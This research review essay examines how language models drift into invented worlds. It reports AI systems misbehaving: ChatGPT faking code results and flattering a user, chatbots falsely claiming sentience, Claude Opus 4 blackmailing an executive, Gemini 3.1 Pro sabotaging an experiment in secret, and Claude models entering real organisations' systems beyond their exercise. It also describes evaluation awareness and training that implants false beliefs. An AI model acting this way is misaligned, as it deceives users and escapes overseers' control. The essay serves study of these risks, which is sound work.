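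A Gemini model labelled each message for 28 features. It classed 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation, 21% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient, and at least 70% as showing signs of sycophancy. The labels are approximate, since they matched the majority view of human raters in 78% of a sample.

Users and chatbots tended to reinforce each other. According to the paper, after a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience within the next three messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, a similar claim became 3.9 times as likely. In the original drift argument, the model supplies all the inventions itself, but here the user supplies some of them and the model uses them in its next reply.

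Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience or ascribed grand significance. Moore and colleagues leave open whether such claims keep people talking or whether people who talk for longer are more likely to elicit them.

Most of the 4,761 conversations were short, with a median length of 14 messages and an average of about 82. Stories that lasted for months must therefore have survived many new chats. Sometimes clearing the context didn't end the fiction because the user reintroduced it. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into further conversations and revised it over time. Other users devised rituals to make sure that "their" chatbot was still the same.

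We can't tell from the logs how often long conversations go wrong, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They also did not check how the share of false claims changed within a conversation, which is what the drift thesis is about. ChatGPT's behaviour in the Brooks case was not unique, though. The logs contain other theories that grew with a chatbot's encouragement, and other chatbots that dismissed evidence against such theories.

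WAER describes another user, James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot. He began to recognise what had happened to him when he came across a newspaper article about Brooks. As with Gemini's second answer, the correction came from a text that his conversation had not shaped.

### Feedback that the model does not write

Code could have exposed the false discovery much earlier, because a program that tries to break strong encryption either recovers the hidden message or fails, whatever story surrounds it. But Brooks learned the result only through ChatGPT's account, and he could not read its programs well enough to notice that it had faked success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the *New York Times*, said that language models asked for code to verify something will often take the easiest route and cheat.

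Many agents see their results more directly. Suppose an agent translating a large program into another programming language invents a function that doesn't exist. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, normally stops and names the missing function. The error message enters the agent's context within seconds, before the agent has written much that depends on the invented function, and the agent can't continue successfully until it deals with the error. Like a proof checker, a compiler raises the recovery probability r.

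This is one reason a long run doesn't have to end far from reality. Brooks's conversation became more elaborate because only the two participants had to accept each new claim. The translated program also has to compile, however confident the earlier text sounds.

However, this kind of feedback can expose only some false claims. If the same agent writes in its notes that the customer wants dates in the American format, although the customer never mentioned dates, the program will still compile and run. When the agent rereads its notes the next day, the invented instruction looks like any other, and the agent may build ten more features around it. Tests could catch the mistake if somebody who knew the customer's wishes had written them. If the agent wrote the tests from its own notes, they would require the American format, and the program would pass.

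A biographer with a search tool is in a similar position. Looking up Marlow's baptism would lead the biographer to replace Whitby with Bristol, and might prevent errors in the chapters on her education. But no archive mentions a jackdaw called Hector, so a search would neither confirm nor refute his existence, and he might stay in the book. Checking mainly removes inventions that contradict some record. Those that remain may be harmless details, or they may include a private motive or conversation that explains much of the story.

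When no compiler or archive can settle a question, the Brooks case suggests giving the claim to another model, worded neutrally and without the earlier conversation. This takes little effort and protects against errors that the first model repeats only because it has already made them. It protects much less against mistakes that both models learned in training, such as an error in an old obituary.

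## Whether models can tell an invented world from the real one when asked

When Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT whether his discovery existed only within their conversation, it told him the discovery was real. A model that gives such an answer may be unable to tell its invention from fact, or it may be able to tell but continue the story because that fits the text so far. In the second case, the right question could be enough to stop the drift.

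Suppose a user gives a model the first chapter of a novel about a real person, Edith Marlow, in which she grows up in Whitby instead of Bristol. If the user asks whether the chapter is true, the model might recognise that it is invented. If the user asks where the heroine goes to school, the model might follow the novel and name a school in Whitby. And if the user then requests an encyclopedia entry about the real Marlow, the model might leave Whitby out without being reminded that the novel is fiction.

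A model can recognize a claim as false when asked about it but fail to use that knowledge while writing. In the hallucination snowballing experiment, models often rejected their own false claims in a new conversation.

### Quizzes about things that do not exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the texts of the Zorban faith. The model that wrote each question also marked one of the four options as correct. Another model, or the same one in a new conversation, then tried to answer the question.

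The models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version, the question writer first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its concept and based the question on that. The match rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. The experimenters tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Always picking the longest option could not explain the models' scores.

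The models treat similar answers to made-up questions as plausible, but they don't necessarily share a detailed imaginary world. For example, one question is about an invented property of particles that grows with the square of their angular momentum, and the models have to say how it relates to the particles' energy density. "Directly proportional" is a sensible guess whatever the property is meant to be.

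Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models noticed that the concepts were invented. They added a fifth option, that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. They also showed the models the textbook paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models identified the paragraphs as fictional much more often than they chose the fifth option for the questions based on them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a fiction when asked directly but fail to use this when they answer questions about it. However, the two tests also differed in the text they showed the models, and a whole paragraph offers more clues than a short question.

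When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its answers more often on the later questions and declined to answer them less often. Longer questions showed the same trend. The increases across the five questions were small, and something other than order or length may have caused them. If the trend is real, models become less likely to object to a text about an invented subject as it grows, which would make drift more likely. But the text also becomes more predictable to other models, so it seems to settle into familiar patterns, as the conversations in the semantic collapse experiment did.

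Models' shared guesses also make a second model less reliable as a check on the first. If both assign high probability to the same invented details, one may classify the other's inventions as real.

### Made-up names and 2025 models

Those 13 models are now more than two years old. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the same gap on 21 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those absent from a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. Some prompts asked whether the thing existed, while others assumed it did and asked what it meant, or when or where it originated.

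Six widely used open models treated the made-up names as real in 16% of answers when asked whether the names existed, and in 33% when asked what they meant. The table gives the rates for a sample of about 1,000 technical terms and includes some models besides these six.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked when it originated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% |
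| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 9% | 67% | 43% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 33% | 87% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 9% | 4% |

When asked whether a made-up term existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always said no, but when asked what the term meant, it explained it about a third of the time. Questions about meaning may be especially likely to lead a model to invent an answer because the parts of a term suggest one. For example, the made-up term "levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition. An explanation presented as a guess from the parts counted as declining to answer, but a plain definition counted as a hallucination.

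Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such gap for made-up events and works, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It treated them as real about 29% of the time, whether it was asked if they existed or what they meant. A small strike that left little trace is harder to rule out than a technical term that no specialist uses.

A model that seems to recognise a fiction may only be unfamiliar with it. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about made-up things, rare real things and common real things. Across models and question types, the rate for made-up things correlated strongly with the rate for rare things (0.76) but only weakly with the rate for common things (0.32). A model that declines to describe a nonexistent botanist might therefore also decline to describe a real but obscure one, because it has seen neither name often enough.

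The experimenters read 64 responses in which a model declined, and 17% of them still contained invented or incorrect information about something related. They also noticed that chatbots with web search often handled made-up names correctly, probably because the search found nothing. Newer models may do better even without search, because the best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply since 2025.

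### Keeping to one view of what is true

A model needs a reasonably stable view of what is real to tell an invented world from the real one. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested nine models for such a view with 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fictional claims. They asked about each statement in several ways. Some prompts asked whether it was true, one asked whether it was true in the real world, and another had the user say they believed it. A further prompt had the user say the statement was false, which should reverse the answer.

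GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller zephyr-7b-alpha were fairly consistent across the rewordings. GPT-3 tended to agree with whatever the user believed, so it confirmed both that affirmative action was necessary and that it wasn't. When asked whether it was true that Canadian butter had changed in 2021, Mistral-7B said yes, but it denied this when the user claimed to believe it.

Khatun and Brown judged the answers by reading them and did not report consistency rates. Some changes in the answers may also have been correct, since a statement about Sherlock Holmes can be true in the stories but false in the real world.

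Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. When the statement was fictional, every story began in a world where it seemed false and had someone discover that it was true. For instance, unicorns are thought not to exist until somebody ventures into the jungle and finds one. Khatun and Brown take this as a sign that the models lacked a view of the world that they could deliberately alter. But it could equally be a habit of plotting, since a discovery gives a 500-word story an obvious climax. The stories even suggest that the models recognized unicorns as fictional, because the characters started out with our beliefs. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

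### Answering by another world's rules

Later tests check whether a model can answer questions about an invented world using that world's facts. *NeoQA* (2025) uses questions about invented news events, and some of the questions have false premises. A premise counts as false if it contradicts the invented events, whatever is true in the real world. For example, if a bridge opens in March in a made-up report, a question about why it opened in May has a false premise.

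A model playing a character may also need to limit its answers to what that character could know. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) examines what models do when they play a dead person and the user asks about something that happened later. For example, Charles Darwin died in 1882, so his character should know nothing about the discovery of radium in 1898. The paper found that models applied this limit inconsistently. It also describes a more generous kind of role-play as plausible, in which the character answers every question as accurately as the model could.

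When a model playing Darwin explains radium, it may not have recognised that Darwin couldn't know about it, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-play across cultures, separates these two failures. The Darwin case differs from the Dock Hill strike because the model has to withhold something true rather than avoid asserting something false.

### A review of a film that does not exist

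People can disagree about which world a request refers to. The online post *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT for famously truthful characters' reviews of nonexistent films, which it supplied. The post argues that an accurate simulation of a truthful character would have admitted to not knowing the film, and that plain next-token prediction explains the result better than simulation does. People rarely post online to say they haven't seen a film, so the training data contain many opinions about films and few admissions of ignorance.

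Several readers replied that ChatGPT had made no mistake. One thought that a review in the style of Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, meant what Spock would write after watching the film. Another pointed out that anyone asked for Spock's review of "Warp Drives for Dummies" would be expected to make up the book's contents. A third suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where "The giant that came to tea" is a real film. Spock is fictional too, so it is not obvious why ChatGPT should simulate a world that contains him but not the film.

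The readers have the better argument about the reviews, because a request for Spock's review implies a reference world, in Liu and colleagues' sense, that contains both Spock and the film. But this defence can't cover every request, because any false statement is true in some world. If a biography wrongly says that Marlow was born in Whitby, that is still an error, even though the statement is true in a world where she was born there.

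In a contrasting example from the same post, ChatGPT would not make up details about one imaginary website, but confidently did so when the user asked it to compare that site with a second imaginary one. The user had not asked for a character or a story, so the answer should be judged against the real internet, and the comparison was an error.

Benchmarks usually avoid the dispute by excluding fiction. *HalluLens* (2025) counts any information about a nonexistent thing as a hallucination. This rule is reasonable for its prompts, such as one asking about an invented animal called "Penapis lusitanica", but it would wrongly penalise Spock's review.

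A longer conversation would be a better test. After the review, the user could ask where to watch the film. A model that keeps the two worlds apart should answer that the film doesn't exist, then be able to return to Spock's voice for a second review. If it names a streaming service instead, it has treated the invented film as real, which is the kind of error the drift thesis is about.

### Telling a test from real use

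A similar question is whether an agent can tell that its own situation is invented. Developers often test agents in made-up companies with made-up staff, where a harmful action would not hurt anyone. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than put to real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. The main result for each model is a quantity called AUROC:

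AUROC = P(test scores higher than real use) + ½ × P(equal scores)

where each comparison is between one random test transcript and one random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had reported values of up to 0.83, but with different transcripts, so the two results don't show how much models have improved.

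The models may have succeeded partly by recognising the type of task, since the test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones included many coding sessions. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged real coding sessions, the average score was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The judging models therefore mistook real sessions for tests about half the time.

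Such false alarms matter because most conversations are real. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, and one conversation in a thousand is a test. Only about 0.4% of the conversations it flags will be tests.

The wording of the question can change the answer. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 hardly ever said that the motivation was to measure a model's performance, but nearly always said that the same transcripts came from an evaluation. Both answers make sense, because a test can consist of a realistic task. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

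### Suspicion without a prompt

Models also suggest unprompted that they may be in a test, at rates that vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found the highest rates in the most recent Claude models it covered. Conflicts between the model's goals and people's goals changed the odds of a model mentioning a test by a factor of two at most. The researchers had expected these conflicts to be a strong clue, since they are more typical of tests than of real use.

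Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a different ranking. They ran 12 models 20 times each in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had reason to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while no other model did so in more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only model that repeatedly sabotaged the experiment in secret. It did this in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, so its suspicion had no clear effect on its behaviour.

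Counts like these can miss many cases. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the model's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of summarised ones, and weak signs in 53% of the full texts but 29% of the summaries. A model could also suspect a test without writing anything about it. Even so, the signs that models do write down can undermine testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

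### What a model does when it decides that a scenario is real

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for agents that deliberately choose harmful actions to reach their goals, related what a model said about its situation to how it behaved. Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. In one version, which Anthropic ran 500 times, it added a notice instructing the model to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting.

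| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | not reported |

When the model stated that the situation was real, it was wrong, and it usually chose blackmail. One explanation is that it behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic therefore suggests that its tests may underestimate misbehaviour in real use, but cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

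The comparison also can't show that the verdict caused the behaviour, because the experimenters did not assign the verdict. Whatever led the model to write "real" in some runs may also have led it to blackmail. Or the verdict may have worked like "Whitby" in Marlow's biography, as a statement in the context that later text had to fit. Experimenters could separate these explanations by writing the verdict into the model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

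Thinking about whether the situation was real seems to have made Claude Opus 4 less likely to blackmail the executive, even when it decided that the situation was real. It did so in 55% of those runs, compared with 86% and 96% of runs in the two main versions without the notice.

### Real organisations taken for part of an exercise

A model that mistakes reality for a test can do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The company found these three cases among 141,006 test runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

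| Model | How it judged the targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but reasoned in two that it must belong to the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | Took the targets for simulated at first, then concluded that one was real | Stopped |

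Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then found reasons to conclude that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged, perhaps because its training data ended earlier. It never revised this conclusion, and when real outside systems reacted to its actions, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. ChatGPT had similarly treated the experts' silence as another event in Brooks's story.

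Unlike in the drift thesis, the models did not invent the false premise here. Their developer had told them they were in a simulation, and security exercises often include realistic details. But Mythos 5 itself supplied the arguments for keeping the premise despite the evidence against it. Even a model that recognises reality may not stop. Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real and carried on, according to Anthropic because it assumed that this was part of the challenge.

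Only the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that a target was real, and Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic says this may be a sign that more advanced models respond better, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different scenarios with different clues. Anthropic thinks it likely that none would have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems belonged to the exercise.

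## What models' internal activations show about real and invented worlds

A model's answer to whether something is real depends heavily on how the question is worded, so researchers have also looked inside the network for a distinction between real and invented things. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use them to compute what comes next. If the context contains a novel in which Edith Marlow grows up in Whitby, the activations might still encode that she really grew up in Bristol, even while the model writes about Whitby.

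### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property off a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements with known answers, such as "Bristol is on the River Avon" and "Bristol is on the River Tyne". The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations, often at the last token. The usual kind of probe then computes

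P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the list of activations. Training adjusts w and b until true statements score high and false ones low. The list w picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, and if true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. A simpler method skips the fitting and takes w to be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

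The researcher then tests the probe on statements it wasn't trained on, which should differ from the training statements in more than topic. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which two kinds of probe failed on negated sentences, even when the training data included negations. A probe that fails this way may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how many people believe a statement.

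Even a probe that passes every test shows only that the activations contain the information. Later layers may not use it. The information may also come from the words themselves rather than from anything the model computed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks for this second possibility by trying to reproduce four published probing results with fixed word vectors, which encode only which words tend to appear near each other, in place of a language model's activations. If the fixed vectors do as well, the original result is no evidence that the model represents a world.

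To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the text changes to match.

### The contents of a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked inside two language models for representations of a whole described world, though a tiny one. Texts in one set, called Alchemy, list the coloured liquids in several beakers and then give a series of actions that change them. The other set came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures in which the layout of rooms is fixed but the locations of objects vary. The researchers did not tell the models what state anything was in after each step, but probes could recover the state of individual beakers and objects from both models' activations. The models' original training on ordinary text contributed more to this than their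 further training on the small worlds.

Li, Nye and Andreas scored the probes by the share of entities and the share of whole states they got entirely right. The second measure is much stricter, because a probe can do well on single entities and still often get the whole state wrong. If a probe reads each of seven beakers correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

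The researchers also edited the activations to represent a state that neither the prompt nor the training data had described. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the instructions the model then generated were often, but not always, consistent with the new state. The same edit did not work on a similar network with random weights, so the edit alone could not have supplied the information. This is tentative evidence that the model used an approximate record of what was in each beaker.

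*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that adding written descriptions of the state to the Alchemy training text made a model better at predicting both the state and the text. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studies ordinary events rather than beakers and reports that models' activations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Johnson and colleagues, who used probes to detect incoherence in stories. A model's activations can therefore contain signs that a story has stopped making sense. The models in *Lost in Stories* still contradicted themselves, so if they had such information, they did not always use it.

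### Good directions from a bad map

The case for drift would be strongest if a model kept a single record of a character's invented life and used it on every page. But a model can produce excellent text without a coherent record of the world it describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the map these directions implied, it was incoherent and included streets that do not exist. The directions also became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours.

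These models were trained only on taxi routes, so the result does not transfer directly to a chatbot trained on millions of descriptions of real cities. But it shows why good text is weak evidence that a model represents a coherent world. A model could make each of Marlow's walks around Whitby plausible on its own, even if no single map could contain them all.

### Where a truth direction comes from

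Language models train on text that isn't labelled true or false, so it isn't obvious why their activations should separate the two. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this separation can arise because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. They trained a one-layer network on artificial text with this pattern. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of what followed. Their experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the same explanation.

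Distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones helps with prediction, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 90% of documents are reliable, with 5% of their claims false, and the other 10% are unreliable, with 60% of their claims false, then 10.5% of all claims are false. After one false claim, the chance that the document is unreliable rises from 10% to 57%, and the chance that its next claim is false rises from 10.5% to 36%.

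A model that learned this pattern would write more false claims after a false one, even if the claims were unrelated. That would be a kind of drift, but it could begin only if the network had computed that the earlier claim was false. The network could do this for "Bristol is on the River Tyne", but not for "Marlow was born in Whitby" if it had never learned her birthplace. A plausible invention would therefore not start this kind of drift.

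Novels complicate the pattern because they put invented people into real streets and real years, and models train on many of them. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. They compared two versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They conclude that fiction mainly contributes the ability to make up plausible people. A model needs this ability to give Marlow a brother called Thomas.

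The comparison can't show that novels cause such inventions, though. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap rather than writing long texts, and it is much smaller than current models. A model that can make up a person also won't necessarily put one into a biography, since it might learn from the same novels that invented brothers belong in fiction.

### True in the world, in the story or for the speaker

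When a model's context contains fiction, a truth direction could track any of several things. For example, a model that has learned that Marlow grew up in Bristol might be given the novel that sets her childhood in Whitby. The table shows how the probe might score "Marlow grew up in Whitby" in each case.

| What the direction follows | Probe's result | Consequence for the drift thesis |
|---|---|---|
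| Truth in our world | False | The model still has the information it needs to correct the text, and any drift is a failure to use it |
| Truth in the story | True | The text has displaced the fact, at least along this direction, and later claims may have to fit the story |
| What the current speaker would assert | True for the novel's narrator, false for an assistant answering a factual question | Drift lasts as long as the role does, and a change of role could end it |

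A model's activations can also contain information about more than one kind of truth at once. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which a character's belief may be wrong. Probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Fiction poses another difficulty for two-way probes, which must classify every statement as true or false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats statements about fictional cities, medicines and words as a third kind that is neither.

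Schouten and colleagues tested how earlier sentences affect a probe's score for a later one. For example, after a description of a picture of four children playing in water, the probe might score the statement that the children in it are wet. The scores generally responded to relevant context, as they should, but they often also shifted after unrelated sentences or random characters. When the researchers moved the activations for the first sentence along the truth direction, the score of the second sentence moved too. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how a model draws conclusions from its context. A model would have to draw such conclusions from an invented detail for that detail to influence its later claims.

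#### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested truth directions in role-play. They gave Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and took the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's score, then

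margin = sum over all questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the correct answers look more factual to the probe, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. The margin became negative even for basic science. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is also the true one. They then trained a better probe on examples from both normal and opposite days, so that it had to use a signal that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

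Even the better probe failed in long conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After these conversations, the probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

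| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Nobody knows for certain whether a language model is conscious, so the chakra questions provide the clearer evidence.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The facts of the scene stayed the same from line to line, which suggests that the scores followed what the speaker would assert rather than what was true in the story. Openly fictional stories moved the scores much less than the conversations did. Adding a story about a civilisation inside the sun to Gemma's context hardly changed them, and a story about a language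 model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more.

The direction therefore best fits what the speaker claims is true. Writing a novel about Marlow would probably change it little, because a model that has written a novel on request has not claimed the novel is true. A conversation like Allan Brooks's is more worrying, because ChatGPT had asserted the false discovery for weeks in its role as an assistant. A false biography raises the same concern, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test one. They also used few conversations and could not establish whether the activations they measured caused the answers. The reversal occurred even when Gemma had not written the conversation itself, and a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change.

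#### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* appears to reach the opposite result. In it, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. They matched false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, with false statements that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones.

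A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B answer identity questions in character every time, but it hardly changed what the probe classified as true. The researchers also tried three kinds of further training. The first used 300 example answers in character. The second was more thorough, training the model on the character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The third, included for comparison, induced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

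| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two cover the characters' outdated beliefs. In the last row, the shift is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of claims.

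After the lightest training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both in their time and now. The model spoke as Darwin but usually gave up his mistaken beliefs when questioned, often while staying in character. The role still had some effect, because false statements that Darwin would have accepted consistently scored higher, relative to the model's normal state, than those he would have rejected.

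This seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One likely reason is that the chakra conversation asserted the claims that the probe tested, whereas a prompt to play Darwin does not mention the aether. The models and probes also differed. Running both tests on one model would show which difference matters. If the assertions matter, taking on a role is fairly harmless, and the risk comes from what the model has already written in that role.

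The scores for unrelated facts held up well in both experiments on Gemma's conversations, and *Social Priors* (2026) found something similar after training. It applied a truth direction from the original Qwen3-32B model to 15 versions trained to treat different descriptions of the world as true, and the AUROC on ordinary statements was still between 0.94 and 1.00. An invented world therefore doesn't have to affect everything a model has learned.

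### False beliefs from training

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared putting a false claim in a model's context with training the model on synthetic documents. To produce the documents, a language model first writes a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It then writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers train another model on them. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, to blatantly false ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

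They tested whether the model used a claim in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, whether it held on to the claim under pressure, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for genuine knowledge. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The indirect tasks for this claim included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.

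A model prompted with the false claim did well on the indirect tasks, but it often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, and its activations distinguished the claim from real knowledge. Training the model on documents worked better. The trained model usually defended plausible claims throughout a debate, and its activations for them resembled those for things it had learned in the ordinary way. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and the activations still distinguished them from real knowledge. For instance, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

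A drifting text affects the model through the context, as a prompt does. These results therefore suggest that a false statement on page two usually leaves what the model learned in training intact, so the model could still use it on page ten. They provide less evidence about inventions that don't conflict with anything the model has learned, which matter most to the drift thesis.

The original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but it still adopted their claims when the researchers trained it on them.

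### Training a model to accept any premise

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any new statement in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the original model followed the false fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86%.

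The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words those activations make more likely. They applied it just after the model had read the fact and counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
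| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations marked a false premise as false before the model began its reply. Special training removed almost all of this signal. Sutradhar and Roger got the same result when they fitted a new lens to each model, so the loss doesn't seem to come from using a lens that only worked on the original model.

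Without the internal warning signal, the models freely built on their premises. One tag stated that Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine, and the model added the name of the studio and the town. Another stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history, the company started in Cupertino in 1976, an OLMo 2 model with the same kind of training replied that Apple had confused people by relabelling its Cupertino offices as its headquarters in 2006. The model invented this event to explain away the evidence, much as ChatGPT explained away the experts' silence in the Brooks case. Researchers had trained these models to behave this way, so the examples illustrate drift without the signal but don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

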